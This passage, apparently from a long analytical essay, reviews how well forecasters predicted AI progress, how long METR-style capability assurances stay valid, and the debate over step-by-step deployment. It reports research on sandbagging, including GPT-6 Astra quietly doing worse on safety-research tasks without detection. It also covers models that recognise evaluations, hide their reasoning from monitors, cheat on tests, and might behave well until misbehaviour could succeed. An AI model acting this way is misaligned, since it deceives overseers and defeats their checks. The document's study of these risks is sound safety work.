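The size of the MATH error depended on the timing of one result. Google's Minerva model raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on June 30, 2022, the last day that counted. If Google had published it a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic. So a single deadline is a poor test of a forecaster when progress comes in jumps.

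Small prizes might be only part of the reason for the error. The average payout was about $80 per person for each benchmark, but Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best MATH score would be above 50.3% by 2026. Minerva reached 50.3% in 2022.

Some forecasters did better the next year. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own predictions for June 2023, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the results on both MATH and MMLU fell near the middle of his ranges. The forecasting website Metaculus did slightly better than him. Hypermind's forecasters were about right on MATH but again missed badly on MMLU. Two questions are a small sample, but they suggest that forecasters can learn from a large error within a year.

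### Experts against superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. The others were superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about geopolitics. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade each other where they disagreed.

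By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what actually happened in AI:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
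| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Experts did worse on climate technology, for example. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Experts expected faster progress in both fields, so their better AI forecasts may reflect general optimism about technology as well as knowledge of AI.

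Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate, but there was still no good evidence that it beat extending the trend. This counts in favour of METR's method of projecting task time horizons.

### A virology test and a laboratory trial

Forecasts about biology bear more directly on safety. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

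Participants thought this ability would multiply the risk by five, but most did not expect AI to have it until after 2030. Within months of the survey, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had it as of April 2025, at least five years earlier than most participants had expected.

Their estimate of the risk should then have risen, but a later survey suggests that people's estimates did not. After August 2025, the institute questioned 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, and their median estimate of the chance of a similar disaster in 2028 was again 0.3%. This group was different and answered a slightly different question, so it may have thought the virology test less important. Or people may say they will change their minds after a warning sign and then not do so.

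The later survey produced an error in the opposite direction. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, describe a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit, in which 153 novices had eight weeks to learn laboratory skills needed to reconstruct a virus. Some had only the internet, while others could also use AI models, some without their usual biological safeguards. Before seeing the results, forecasters predicted how many novices would complete all three main tasks:

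| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters expected novices with AI to succeed about five times as often as they did. Virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off. The difference between the two groups of novices was not statistically significant, so the trial does not show that AI made them worse. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, and nine raised it.

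AI passed the virology test years earlier than forecasters had expected, but it helped beginners in a laboratory far less than they had expected. Someone evaluating an assurance could therefore need to adjust forecasts of test scores upward and forecasts of practical help downward.

### The continuing expert panel

In June 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Few of its questions have reached their deadlines, but two already have informative results.

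One survey question concerned METR's task time horizon at an 80% success rate, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts had expected roughly that much progress to take eight months. Their forecast is for December 31, but an increase of another 18 minutes would already match it.

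The other question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) records answers from 277 experts between August and September 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert put the chance at 60% by 2040, or about 6% a year if the chance were the same every year. According to Live Science, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow, on September 8, 2026. One early success does not prove that 60% was too low, but it fits the pattern of forecasts that were too low on mathematics tests.

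Superforecasters have also become less cautious than they were in 2022. In the 2026 survey, their median date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028, while the experts' was 2030. For AI that can outperform a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost, the superforecasters' median was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. It is too early to score any of these dates, and the 2047 and 2050 dates assume that such AI arrives this century, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely.

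### Forecasts that were too fast or about right

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 settled questions and found no overall bias towards underestimating or overestimating AI progress. Forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks but too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Most of the questions came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they provide little evidence about forecasting accuracy since then.

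Forecasts for 2025 were closer on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Some of the survey questions were about OpenAI's own risk ratings.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
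| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, real programming problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| OpenAI raises its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk level to High | 30% chance | It did |

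These forecasters expected unusually fast progress, but their forecasts for cybersecurity and revenue were still far too low. The outcome of the last question depended partly on OpenAI's caution, since the company first applied the High level as a precaution. Even so, anyone who relied on a 70% chance of no change would have been surprised by the kind of event that safety policies are meant to track.

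*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known forecast that predicted faster AI progress than has occurred. In its scenario, AI automates programming and then research, and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later, so a delay counts against the scenario more than against their full forecast.

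*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), written by some of the same people as the AI 2027 scenario, estimated that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, so developments that take 12 months in the scenario would take about 18. Averaging over individual predictions rather than categories gives 75% instead. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction.

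By August 2026 the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). But the graders had dropped older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, where the actual scores had fallen well short. The change of questions may therefore explain part of the improvement. The graders also acknowledged that China had not consolidated its AI projects as the scenario described, and that public attention to AI had grown much less than predicted.

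Other assessments found the scenario more accurate. In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* put progress only about a month behind the scenario. The forecasting company FutureSearch had expected superhuman programmers to arrive later than the scenario did, but found after a year that many of the scenario's specific predictions looked "scarily close".

Company leaders may also have a better recent record than Musk's failed predictions suggest. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had expected progress to be much slower than it was, AI experts somewhat slower, and company leaders slightly faster, with developments the leaders expected within six months usually taking six to 18 months. OpenAI, for example, aimed to have an "automated research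 intern" by September 2026 and announced that month that it had succeeded. This is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because OpenAI chose the goal, worked towards it and judged the result.

Some published records can't be used to judge how accurate forecasters are. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses from 2018 to 2025. The predictions had no probabilities attached, so nobody can tell whether that is a good result.

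### Correcting a 5% forecast

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time. Suppose an evaluator gave each of 40 events a 5% chance, and ten of them happened. That is a rate of 25%, five times the forecast. A reader who knows nothing else should take the evaluator's next "under 5%" to mean about 25%.

The 25% figure is uncertain because it is based on only 40 events. The underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 40%, and the range is wider if one advance caused several of the ten surprises. The record is also not direct evidence about forecasts of 1% or 0.1%. Multiplying every probability by five would be too simple a correction, since it would turn 30% into 150%.

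The tournament's results do not provide such a correction either. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to four AI results that all happened, but the table above lists only outcomes that occurred. To measure calibration, someone would also have to count the events that superforecasters considered about 10% likely and that did not happen. Many of the tournament's other questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur.

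Even a sound correction for benchmark scores might be wrong for catastrophe, because a dangerous ability is only one of the things a catastrophe requires. Somebody also has to misuse the ability, or a model has to act on bad goals, and safeguards have to fail. Suppose an assessor gives a 5% chance that a dangerous ability will arrive this year and a 2% chance that it would then lead to catastrophe:

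| | Ability arrives | Catastrophe if it does | Total risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assessor's forecast | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| After correcting the first number | 25% | 2% | 0.5% |
| After correcting both numbers | 25% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The last row shows the result if the assessor overestimated the practical harm fivefold, as forecasters overestimated the success of novices with AI. The two errors then cancel out. They could instead reinforce each other if safeguards turned out weaker than the assessor believed, as Anthropic's weapons filters did.

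People also respond differently to benchmarks and catastrophes. Developers work hard to raise benchmark scores, so forecasters who underestimate that effort will predict scores that are too low. Developers and governments try to prevent catastrophes, and they may try harder as the danger becomes clearer. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that politics and culture will increasingly determine how AI turns out, and that even people with a good record of forecasting AI capabilities have done worse in those areas.

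A reader also cannot simply adopt the risk estimates of whoever predicted benchmarks best. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of existential risk by 2100 were all close to zero. The risk estimates themselves cannot yet be scored because no such catastrophe has occurred. In the Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts and superforecasters considered a major harmful event driven by AI more likely than not by 2050, a forecast that may not be resolved for decades.

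The correction is easier to justify for the forecasts inside an assurance. If a developer gives a 5% chance that its next model will cross a capability threshold, and similar forecasts have failed 25% of the time, a reader has good reason to raise the 5%. How much the overall risk rises depends on what the developer expects to happen after the model crosses the threshold. No record of capability forecasts, including METR's bound for April 2026, can settle that.

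## How far ahead can capability tests see?

Forecasters have often missed badly one to three years ahead, but a six-month assurance needs a forecast for only six months. How much of that time the evidence covers depends on how capable models already are, how fast they are improving and how far they can go before the assurance no longer holds:

usable assurance period = doubling time × log₂(limit ÷ present capability) − lead time

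Dividing the limit by the present capability gives the factor by which capability must grow to reach the limit. The logarithm converts that factor into doublings, so an eightfold increase is three doublings. The lead time is how far ahead a developer's unreleased models are of the one evaluators tested. It must be subtracted from the total time because those models will reach the limit first.

For example, METR estimated in November 2025 that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a task time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes at a 50% success rate. METR's argument for low risk covered horizons up to 20 hours, which is 7.4 times as long, or 2.9 doublings. METR did not say that models become dangerous at 20 hours, so the period ends when this argument no longer applies, which could be long before a catastrophe becomes possible. The table also includes results for a starting horizon of 5 hours 50 minutes, the top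 of METR's 95% interval, and uses the 60-day lead time that METR assumed.

| Doubling time | Months from 2 h 42 min | After lead time | Months from 5 h 50 min | After lead time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months | 20 | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| 4 months | 12 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| 2 months | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A six-month assurance fits comfortably in the first two rows if the central estimate is right. It doesn't quite fit if horizons double every four months and the true starting point is 5 hours 50 minutes. That combination is more pessimistic than METR's worst case, because METR calculated how likely a high starting point and fast growth were to coincide.

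Raising the limit would extend the period only a little. If METR could show that models are safe up to a time horizon of 40 hours instead of 20, the period would grow by one doubling time, which might be only four months. If a model's true time horizon is twice the measured one, the period is one doubling time shorter.

The formula assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of time. Nguyen and Fithian found that, for tasks longer than about 30 minutes, difficulty for AI rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of task length, so going from 3 to 6 hours should be roughly as hard as going from 6 to 12. This supports the assumption within the range of the example.

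Publication delays use up part of the period too. METR (2026) recorded its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23 and published them on November 9, 47 days later. If horizons double every two months, they grow by about 70% in that time.

### What a doubled pace does to the formula

The two-month row may describe Anthropic now. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks to assess whether AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

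METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Brinsa explains that METR could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones by using the date when most of Anthropic's employees got access. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

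The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The faster pace is therefore better established for Anthropic than for the industry.

If a faster-rising index means that task time horizons double correspondingly faster, the four-month doubling time shrinks as follows:

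| Pace compared with before | Doubling time | Months from 2 h 42 min to 20 h | After a two-month lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 4.0 months | 11.6 | 9.6 |
| 1.4 times (all developers) | 2.9 months | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| 1.5 times | 2.7 months | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| 1.9 times | 2.1 months | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| 2.8 times | 1.4 months | 4.1 | 2.1 |

At 1.9 times the old pace, the usable period falls by more than half because the lead time doesn't shrink with everything else. An evaluator who kept issuing six-month assurances would have no evidence for about two months of each one.

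The cause of the speed-up affects what to expect next. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably influenced its start in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

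Outsiders can't check most of this. METR saw material it could not describe publicly, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help competitors, which is reasonable, but readers therefore have to take the 80% on trust. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

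The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. AI agents were too weak at the time to have helped much. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so nostalgebraist suggests that the same training method may have produced its gains later at Anthropic. This would explain why the whole field has not sped up twice. METR's evidence for attributing the speedup to AI might counter this explanation, but Anthropic redacted it.

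Anthropic's pace may settle at about twice the old one if nostalgebraist is right, but if AI is the main cause, each better model could speed up work on the next. Cotra warns that such compounding, extrapolated naively, leads to superintelligence within a year. But Cotra also says that faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the doubled pace.

Suppose the first doubling takes 2.1 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The 2.9 doublings from 2 hours 42 minutes to 20 hours would then take 5.5 months instead of 6.1. Over longer periods the difference is much larger, because ten doublings would take 21 months at a constant pace, while any number would fit into that time with the compounding speedup. A mistake about compounding therefore need not invalidate a short assurance, but it would invalidate a multi-year one.

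### When models outgrow the tests

The formula also needs a figure for present capability, which is becoming harder to measure. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months and the limit is 20 hours, the low end of that range leaves nearly eight months before subtracting lead time, while the high end means the model has already passed the limit.

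Much of this uncertainty comes from saturation. When a model passes nearly every task, its score depends on the few it fails, and the human completion times for many of the longest tasks are only estimates. METR found that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. That leaves at most 1.3 months before the 20-hour limit, less than the two months METR allowed for unreleased models. Extending the argument would require good reasons to believe models are safe at some higher limit, and tasks long enough to test whether they are below it.

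In June 2026, METR could not put an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's capabilities. The model generally did better than the early Mythos Preview on METR's hardest software tasks and solved some that had defeated every public model METR had tested. But METR saw it occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. These observations are useful, but they don't provide a number for the formula. METR wrote that a more confident assessment would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

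For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, the developer: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR had ten business days of access and ran a few tests of its own, including a competition to train a small language model quickly. Anthropic judged that the model's effect on its research was in line with current trends and cited METR's external testing as consistent with this. The agreement provides less independent support than it appears to, because most of METR's evidence came from Anthropic.

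METR has been building harder tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported new results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The updated collection includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks can restore a usable upper limit for a while. But they take longer to create, and paying an expert to spend weeks on each one to time it is expensive, so evaluators will probably have to estimate more of the task lengths.

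### Abilities that a test can miss

Even a test with plenty of hard tasks can underestimate a model's ability, because developers keep finding ways to improve a finished model's performance. An assurance has to hold even if people find new ones after the test. METR's *Notes* describe an experiment in which four models received a small amount of further training in following instructions about how they write their reasoning. Their average success on tasks unlike those in the training rose from 2.9% to 8.8%, so a test of the original models would have measured only about a third of the success rate they could reach.

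Scoring decisions can change a result as much as further training can. METR's alternative estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which counts cheating as success and omits faulty tasks, was about 5 hours 15 minutes. At a four-month doubling time, that cuts the period before lead time from almost 12 months to less than eight. The top of that estimate's interval, 17.4 hours, would leave less than one month.

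A model could also underperform on purpose. METR looked for signs of this in samples of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's written reasoning, but such checks are becoming less reliable. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to.

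The institute also found that in 96% of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment test. Anthropic's own audits used tools that read a model's internal states. In 43% of transcripts, these tools indicated that Mythos 5.2 took the situation for a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. These figures don't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, an omission that cheema (2026) criticises in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

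Test recognition undermines alignment tests more than capability tests, because a model that recognises a capability test may still perform as well as it can. But METR's researchers compared 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests and found that recent models are getting better at telling the two apart. A model that deliberately underperformed on capability tests would therefore be better able to identify them.

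OpenAI's November 2026 study, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, gave GPT-6 Astra matched programming tasks that differed in their stated purpose. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was for capabilities research and about 10% when it was for safety research. It did not say that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, so an assurance based on testing that model would not have held for GPT-6 Astra.

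OpenAI linked the gap to the model's ethical doubts about some of the work and did not find that the model was trying to appear safe. Even so, anyone who had measured GPT-6 Astra only on the safety tasks would have underestimated it by more than a third. Tests of dangerous abilities carry a similar risk, since they often involve tasks a model may object to.

### Could anyone have foreseen Mythos Preview?

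The formula assumes smooth progress, so a sudden jump can shorten an assurance by months. In January 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon, at about five hours, Cotra expected the longest at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be above 15. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and reached about 12 hours. At a four-month doubling time, the horizon would have grown by only about half, to less than eight hours. Cotra did not take the exact 12-hour figure literally, but by March considered the January forecast much too conservative.

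Predictions work better once a model has taken some tests. On April 7, before METR had published a time horizon for Mythos Preview, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) estimated one from the model's scores on other benchmarks. Across 14 earlier reasoning models, combined benchmark scores accounted for about 98% of the variation in time horizons, and the same relationship predicted 16 hours for Mythos Preview. METR later reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours, which fits this estimate but would also fit a true horizon of 30 or 60 hours.

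Donahue's method converts one measurement into another. It can save time once a model exists, but a six-month assurance has to cover models that haven't been trained yet. To predict those, forecasters need to know how much a model will improve with more computation and better algorithms, and then what the improved model will be able to do. Developers have the best data for this, but Anthropic's forecasts are not public, so outsiders can't track their accuracy.

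Independent specialists also underestimated the acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected it to be substantial, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress this year by only 15% to 30%.

People can disagree about whether a model's capabilities jumped even after seeing its test results. Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. *How good is Mythos?* uses only public data and finds the two models essentially tied on comparable cybersecurity tests, with Mythos Preview on trend or a few weeks ahead. On other benchmarks, Mythos Preview's lead was usually a month or two. It was about three months on one programming test, where the model may have memorised some answers.

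Whether a model appears to break the trend also depends on what it is compared with. Todd reports that Mythos Preview appeared to make about six months of progress in 2.2 months on Anthropic's index, although outside estimates put it on trend. A commenter replied that both judgements use the same scores from Anthropic. The technology writer Ramez Naam argued that Mythos Preview broke the trend for Claude models but not for the field, because Claude had moved from well behind OpenAI's models to slightly ahead. Mowshowitz discusses this argument in *Claude Mythos #3*, but he prefers to compare Claude models with earlier Claude models and concludes that there was a break.

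That is the right comparison for an assurance about Anthropic's next models. An assurance about the whole industry should use the leading model from any developer, and by that measure the jump was smaller. A new model can therefore surprise everyone who relied on its developer's trend while barely changing the industry trend.

It also matters whether Mythos Preview was a single jump or the start of faster growth. A single jump of one doubling shortens only the current assurance period, by one doubling time, while faster growth shortens every later period. Mowshowitz writes that public models alone fit a single jump fairly well, but that adding Anthropic's unreleased models raises the estimated pace from 1.7 to 1.9 times the old one and makes a single jump hard to defend. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) re-plots the data and fits a jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth 1.63 times as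 fast as before. So Mythos Preview was probably both a jump and the start of faster growth, and outsiders needed data from unreleased models to see this.

### When tests make models look too capable

All these problems shorten the usable period, but tests can also overstate what models can do in practice, which would lengthen it. In March 2026, METR reported that even when recent AI agents' code changes pass the tests in a common programming benchmark, project maintainers would reject about half of them. METR's newest tests show a similar weakness in judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

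The largest reported gap is for work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Naam also finds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October.

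Some of the gap may come from how the comparison was made. Naam's estimates convert a benchmark index into time horizons instead of using METR's direct measurements, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for an AI agent to finish. If more than a fifth were impossible, no agent could reach 80% success. The analysis also includes little data from Anthropic, which may be ahead. The analysis is still good evidence that a long time horizon on a test doesn't mean AI can do equally long tasks in an ordinary job.

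Evidence of this kind can go out of date quickly. METR's finding that AI made experienced developers 19% slower dates from early 2025, with an interval of 2% to 39%. METR (2026) believes AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026, but could not measure the change well. METR had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and some developers used several agents at once, which made their working time hard to record.

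A constant gap between tests and practice adds time to the formula only once. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which adds 20 months if horizons double every four months and ten months if they double every two. An evaluator can claim that extra time only if the limit refers to practical ability. METR had already used the gap in its November 2025 argument that models with horizons below 20 hours were safe, so adding the extra time for that limit would count the gap twice.

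Weak practical ability may also be less reassuring about automated research than it seems. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training at Anthropic. But METR also judged that the company's pace had roughly doubled and that AI was responsible for most of the increase.

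## Is it reasonable to vouch for only one step at a time?

Developers can use capability tests to forecast only months ahead, so assurances backed by this evidence can't cover a longer period. Defenders consider this approach honest, because a company shouldn't vouch for systems it can't examine. Critics reply that a company can make a series of defensible decisions and still end up in a situation it would never have agreed to.

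### The case for short assurances

A developer can attack its current model's safeguards, read samples of its reasoning and watch how people use it. Outsiders can check some of the results. An assurance about the models of 2030 would depend on guesses about their abilities, training and users.

Defenders also expect each release to teach the developer how to make the next one safer. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive as a sudden jump. On that view, the only way to prepare was to treat weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need, which is why OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, so it releases each one and learns from it, a practice it calls "iterative deployment".

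OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures by an internal model that was trained for long-running tasks and available to some staff. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. The company took this as support for iterative deployment. It is a good example of learning from use, but it also shows that the tests OpenAI relied on before giving staff access had missed the problem.

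Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a broader defence in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt new methods slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. That would give society time to notice and correct problems. They recommend policies that build resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it, because such policies help whichever forecast turns out right.

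An if-then commitment links a short assurance to later steps. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a form in which a developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability. Karnofsky (2024), who had helped METR design the first policies of this kind, adds that the developer will delay if it needs to. The developer only has to test for the dangerous capability, not predict when it will arrive, so it can release harmless models freely and still have a plan for dangerous ones.

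Safety practices may also improve faster through use. Karnofsky (2024) argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that companies should introduce early versions of these practices and improve them, as they do with products, because this may be the best hope of reducing risk fast enough.

### The case against

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), deny that lessons from weak systems will carry over to strong ones. They argue that engineers can test their methods only on AI that is too weak to take over, but the methods have to work the first time on AI that is strong enough. They compare this to launching a space probe, which nobody can bring back for repairs. On this view, even a hundred successful small steps could leave developers unprepared for the step to AI that is able to take over.

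The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a reply to OpenAI's account of iterative deployment. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that OpenAI's plan for preventing a superintelligence from killing everyone relies on unproven assumptions, and that OpenAI should take responsibility for proving them. Releasing the current model safely does not prove those assumptions.

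Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objects to the burden of proof in the same document. According to Fortune (2025), he thinks it inclines the company to release a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That standard excludes a danger that will arrive three models from now, because it isn't immediate.

Mowshowitz applies this kind of criticism to a rolling assurance. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report assesses misalignment only in present models, though it includes ways they could corrupt later ones. Mowshowitz would like such a report to also project the risk from future models, explain what Anthropic needs to do about it, and say whether that work is on schedule. For one route to sabotage, Anthropic wrote that better protection should be possible and that it would invest in it "if required". Mowshowitz asks when that would be and what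 it would take, and he wants an if-then commitment. He largely accepts the narrow scope because the report is already very long, but his objection would apply equally to later editions.

### Would warning signs come before disaster?

Step-by-step release is much safer if models misbehave in small ways before they can do so in large ones. OpenAI's long-running model did, and models have also cheated on tests and broken into computer systems while they were apparently still too weak to cause a catastrophe.

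These signs help only if somebody notices them. According to a letter from members of Congress, published by Rep. Casar's office, the earliest computer intrusion Anthropic had disclosed by then went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. If task time horizons double every two months, they grow almost threefold in three months, so a developer may learn about an old model's failure after building a much stronger model.

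Capable models may also stop showing warning signs. Mowshowitz expects tipping points, because a model that understands it would be caught misbehaving has a reason to behave well until it is likely to succeed. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, is far more favourable to gradual progress, but he also acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some key risks may appear only in highly advanced systems and so would be hard to study beforehand.

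A warning can also be too ambiguous to act on. Anthropic strengthened its biological safeguards as a precaution, and more than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone" and thinks it was a mistake to imagine that one threshold could be both early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough to persuade governments.

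*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that people have already ignored clear warnings. In 2020, somebody might have promised to pause if AI appeared deceptive or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done both or come close, so the post concludes that companies should pause now. But it is easy to write an imaginary commitment with hindsight, and somebody writing one in 2020 might not have expected this behaviour in models too weak to do much harm with it. The post is more convincing as evidence that people get used to warning signs unless they have agreed beforehand how to respond.

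### Could a developer stop in time?

OpenAI's pause shows that a company can stop using one internal model for a while. Anthropic also delayed the wide release of Claude Mythos Preview and decided to keep Model 2 internal. These were real restraints, but neither company stopped developing more capable models.

A longer stop becomes harder as a company grows, because more customers depend on its models, more investors expect a return, and competitors have more to gain from its absence. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's earlier policy would have required it to pause or slow down if it announced that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, which could have been extremely damaging to the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but such pressure could bias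 every assurance in a series in the same direction.

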